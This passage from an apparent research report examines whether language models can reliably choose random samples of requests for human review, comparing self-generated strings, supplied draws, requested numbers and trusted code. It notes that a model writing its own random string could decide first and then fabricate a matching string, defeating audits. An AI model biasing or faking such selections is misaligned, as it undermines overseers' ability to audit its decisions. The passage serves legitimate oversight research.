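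The method works only if the model does the arithmetic correctly. Misaki and Akiba found that smaller models often could not, and that the bias returned when a model used only the first character of its string. They did not test rare yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to pick an item for a 1% review. Audits pose a further problem because the model writes the string itself, so nobody can show afterwards that it did not decide first and then write a string to match.

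### Supplying the draw

The most reliable remedy was to give the models a random number from outside (a *supplied draw*). Ezaki and colleagues added a number between 0 and 1 to each request, in a field named "random_draw", without telling the models how to use it. To send 1% of requests to review, a model should pick those whose number is below 0.01.

In a batch of 1,008 requests, each of the four models followed the draw in at least 1,004 cases. This agreement is weak evidence by itself, because only six draws required review and a model that approved everything would have matched the other 1,002. But each model picked all six. Gemini also picked four requests with draws above 0.99, as if it sometimes took the highest 1% as well as the lowest, and Claude picked one with a draw of 0.0114.

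Six successes out of six are weak evidence about a single model, since a model that missed 39% of such draws would still catch all six about 5% of the time. In a more reassuring earlier test, the researchers made half of the draws low enough to call for review, and the models followed the draw in 383 of 384 answers. The models could clearly use the draw as intended, but it is uncertain how reliably they would do so in a long run of requests where it rarely calls for review.

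Foster got a similar result by letting models request a random number. When the models were told the probabilities to use, the six models' average errors fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to between 1 and 3, about as low as chance variation allows. But in a version of matching pennies where the models also had to work out the right probabilities, some often didn't request a number. Gemma 4 requested one in only 7% of its decisions in the two versions with unequal prizes. An opponent could still exploit the habits of four of the six models. An overseer should therefore give the model both the review rate and a random number.

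Anyone who asks a model to pick a sample has to check where the random numbers come from. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run their own code to generate random numbers. The code usually set no seed, and the system that ran it apparently started from the same seed each time, so separate requests got the same number. Telling the models to take the seed from the current time helped, but not all of them did so consistently.

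Ezaki and colleagues recommend generating a fresh random number for each decision in code that the overseer trusts, where senders can neither influence nor predict it. The same code can also make the selection by comparing the number with 0.01. Unlike Gemini, it will not add four requests of its own. The researchers did not test this option, but programs of this kind already draw ballots for election audits. The model can still help after the code has chosen, for example by summarising the request for the reviewer.
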